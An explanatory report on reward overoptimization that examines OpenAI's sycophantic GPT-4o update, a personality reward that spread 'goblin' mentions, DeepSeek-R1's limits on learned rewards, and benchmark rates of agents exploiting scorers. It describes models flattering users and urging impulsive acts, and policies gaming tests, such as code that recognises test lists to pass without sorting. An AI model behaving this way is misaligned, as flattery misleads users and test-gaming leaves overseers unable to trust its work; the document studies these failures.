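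### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

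OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that the button feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

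OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned clicks into a score. Users can't click on every response a policy generates during training, so the company presumably trained a model to predict their clicks. If so, the new signal was a learned reward like those in the experiments.

Adding one reward signal can undo the effect of another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the primary reward gives a candid response 1 point more than a flattering one, and the click reward gives the flattering one 2 points more. The combined reward then favors the flattering response by 1 point.

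| Weight on primary reward | Weight on click reward | Lead of the candid response |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.2 |

Once the click reward has more than a third of the weight, the flattering response scores higher, so training reinforces it from the first step. The same number of steps that was safe under the old weights would produce a sycophantic policy. The GPT-4o episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer optimizes a fixed reward harder. OpenAI did not report how much sycophancy rose, nor did it give measurements from different points in the training run, which might have shown whether stopping earlier would have helped.

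A shorter account from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is compatible with the longer explanation, because a click records a reaction to one response, usually soon after the user reads it. A user can give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan long before the plan fails.

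### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI tested the update before launch. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.

The measures in OpenAI's A/B test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two responses, and how much people used the product. The update had been trained partly on the same kind of clicks, so a good result could mean only that training had made favorable clicks more common. OpenAI's account doesn't state this weakness explicitly. For the same reason, testing an overoptimized policy on new prompts with its own reward model doesn't reveal the overoptimization.

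The expert testers depended less on those clicks, and some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had no instructions to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The company chose to trust the favourable numbers over the vague unease of experienced staff, and later called this the wrong decision.

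Most of the changes OpenAI then announced concern how it approves a release. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI also planned to change how it collects and uses feedback for the reward, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and to refine its training methods to make the model less sycophantic.

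Rewarding long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that users come to regret. But long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, because some people may stay satisfied for years with an assistant that never challenges them. OpenAI published no before-and-after measurements for any of these changes.

### A personality reward and a habit of mentioning goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced an odd verbal habit to a reward signal. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming until use of both words rose again with GPT-5.4.

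The increase was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as all other ChatGPT responses. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, so some difference was likely even without a faulty reward.

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same task that did and didn't mention these creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses with creatures. OpenAI doesn't specify what produced these scores, but a learned grader seems likely because playfulness is hard to check with a simple program.

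OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins also increased without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses, they might triple from 0.02% to 0.06% of other responses.

Later training could reinforce a model's tendency to mention goblins and other creatures. OpenAI uses some responses written during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before anyone identified the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become more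 common.

A KL penalty is also less effective against habits that pass from one model to the next in this way. If the fine-tuning examples contain a habit, the reference policy learns it before reinforcement learning begins. The penalty then discourages the new policy from dropping the habit, when it should have discouraged the policy from acquiring it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered its training data for them. It had already trained GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction in Codex to suppress the words in that model.

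The goblins are a clear case of reward hacking, but they have not been shown to be a case of overoptimization. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared as training went on. This comes closer to showing the effect of increasing optimization pressure than anything in its account of GPT-4o, but it measured a habit, not the quality of the responses. The comparison between model versions is even weaker evidence about pressure, because much more than the amount of training changed from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

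The case also shows why such disclosures are likely to be selective. OpenAI noticed the pattern only because "goblin" is rare and memorable enough for users and employees to remark on it. A reward that made answers slightly longer or more confident would not produce such a noticeable pattern. Developers can report only the failures they notice, and they choose which of those to publish, so the number of published cases can't be used to estimate how often learned rewards fail in deployed systems.

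### Why DeepSeek left learned rewards out of reasoning training

The Chinese developer DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for the longest part of its training. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* introduced two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, using fixed rules to calculate rewards. A program compared the policy's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran its code for coding problems on test cases. Another rule rewarded the policy for marking its reasoning as separate from its answer.

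DeepSeek rejected two kinds of learned reward for these tasks, one that scores the final answer and one that scores the reasoning steps. It had found that such rewards may lead to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them to keep up with the policy would also take more computing power and complicate the process. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeat these reasons in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature* that September, and present the risk of hacking as something they observed, not just a theoretical concern.

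The *Nature* version also reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The KL penalty did little to hold the policy near its starting point, because its coefficient was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty could slow movement between replacements, but it didn't limit the total distance.

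The policy trained for a long time with almost no restraint and kept improving at the task that the programs checked. Guo and colleagues don't report a matched run with a learned reward, so we can't tell whether one would have failed on the same problems. Their account shows, however, that a leading developer considered the risk serious enough to restrict the longest training to tasks with checkable answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes one researcher as saying that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

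### Exploiting a programmed scorer

Policies can exploit scoring programs as well as reward models. If a program tests a sorting function on only three lists, code that recognizes those lists and returns the right answers passes every test without being able to sort. The developer can fix this flaw by adding hidden tests. A reward model's preference for a confident tone is harder to find and remove, because no single line of code contains it.

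*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often models use similar exploits when working as agents with tools. It tests all the models on the same tasks in the same environment.

| Developer | Model | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek | R1-Zero | 13.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.9% |
| OpenAI | o1 | 6.8% |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 7.1% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 8.4% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 11.8% |

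V3 and R1-Zero share a pretrained model, but DeepSeek gave V3 mostly supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero only reinforcement learning. Because all of their later training differs, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* treats the gap between them as a strong association rather than a controlled test of reinforcement learning. The OpenAI models differ in even more ways, including capability.

These rates aren't evidence about learned rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero entirely on programmed rewards, so a learned model of human preferences can't have caused its high rate. The benchmark also tests finished models on new tasks, so it doesn't measure whether they exploited their rewards during training. A policy that has learned to look for shortcuts might find a reward model's flaws sooner, but how soon gold reward fell would also depend on those flaws, which the benchmark doesn't test.

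### Four hundred steps with preference rewards

After training with programmed rewards, R1-Zero gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it had limited ability at tasks such as writing. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added fine-tuning on examples and a final stage of reinforcement learning that included learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Guo and colleagues took several precautions with the helpfulness reward model. They had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, in random order, so that a preference for whichever response came first would tend to cancel out. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and made sure preferred responses in the dataset were about as long as rejected ones. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it.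 A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the answer.

Discarding the close pairs reduces noise in the labels, but it may make the reward model less reliable later in training. Once most of a policy's responses are good, the differences between them resemble the ones that the filter removed, and the reward model was trained on few examples of those.

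Despite the precautions, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. R1-Zero's run on programmed rewards was 26 times as long as those 400 steps. Guo and colleagues explain that more steps with the preference reward may lead to hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, they used human annotation to create examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They describe training on such tasks at a larger scale as an unsolved problem.

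DeepSeek also published a curve from a run with the helpfulness reward. Over about 700 steps, the reward rose while the policy's success rate fell on programming competition problems from Codeforces. The plot's axis runs from 28% to 36% of problems solved at the first attempt, so the drop was at most 8 percentage points.

DeepSeek presents the curve as reward hacking, but the policy might instead have become more helpful on ordinary requests while getting worse at programming. The reward model was trained on ordinary requests and wasn't meant to measure programming skill. DeepSeek reports a similar trade-off with a programmed reward for keeping the policy's reasoning in one language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, that reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance, and DeepSeek used it anyway because the result was easier to read. Telling the two explanations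 of the curve apart would require comparing responses from early and late in training to the kind of request that the helpfulness reward was designed to score.

In the finished model, coding did not decline. These are R1's results before and after the final stage:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat, win rate) | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (chat, win rate) | 75.6% | 92.3% |
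| Codeforces (rating) | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programs solved) | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| AIME 2024 (problems solved) | 78.1% | 79.8% |

The programmed rewards for mathematics and code remained in use throughout this stage, which probably protected those skills. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the preference rewards, because training ran for 1,300 steps before they were added.

The gain on Arena-Hard also calls for some caution. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the training reward and the benchmark relied on similar judgements. As in Bhatnagar's experiments with images, a judge that resembles the training signal can overstate an improvement. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a separate benchmark, but its judge is also a language model.

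Guo and colleagues don't report how R1 would have scored with 200 or 800 steps of preference rewards, so 400 worked in their recipe but wasn't shown to be the best number. Another developer couldn't safely copy it, because the safe number depends on the reward model and on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.
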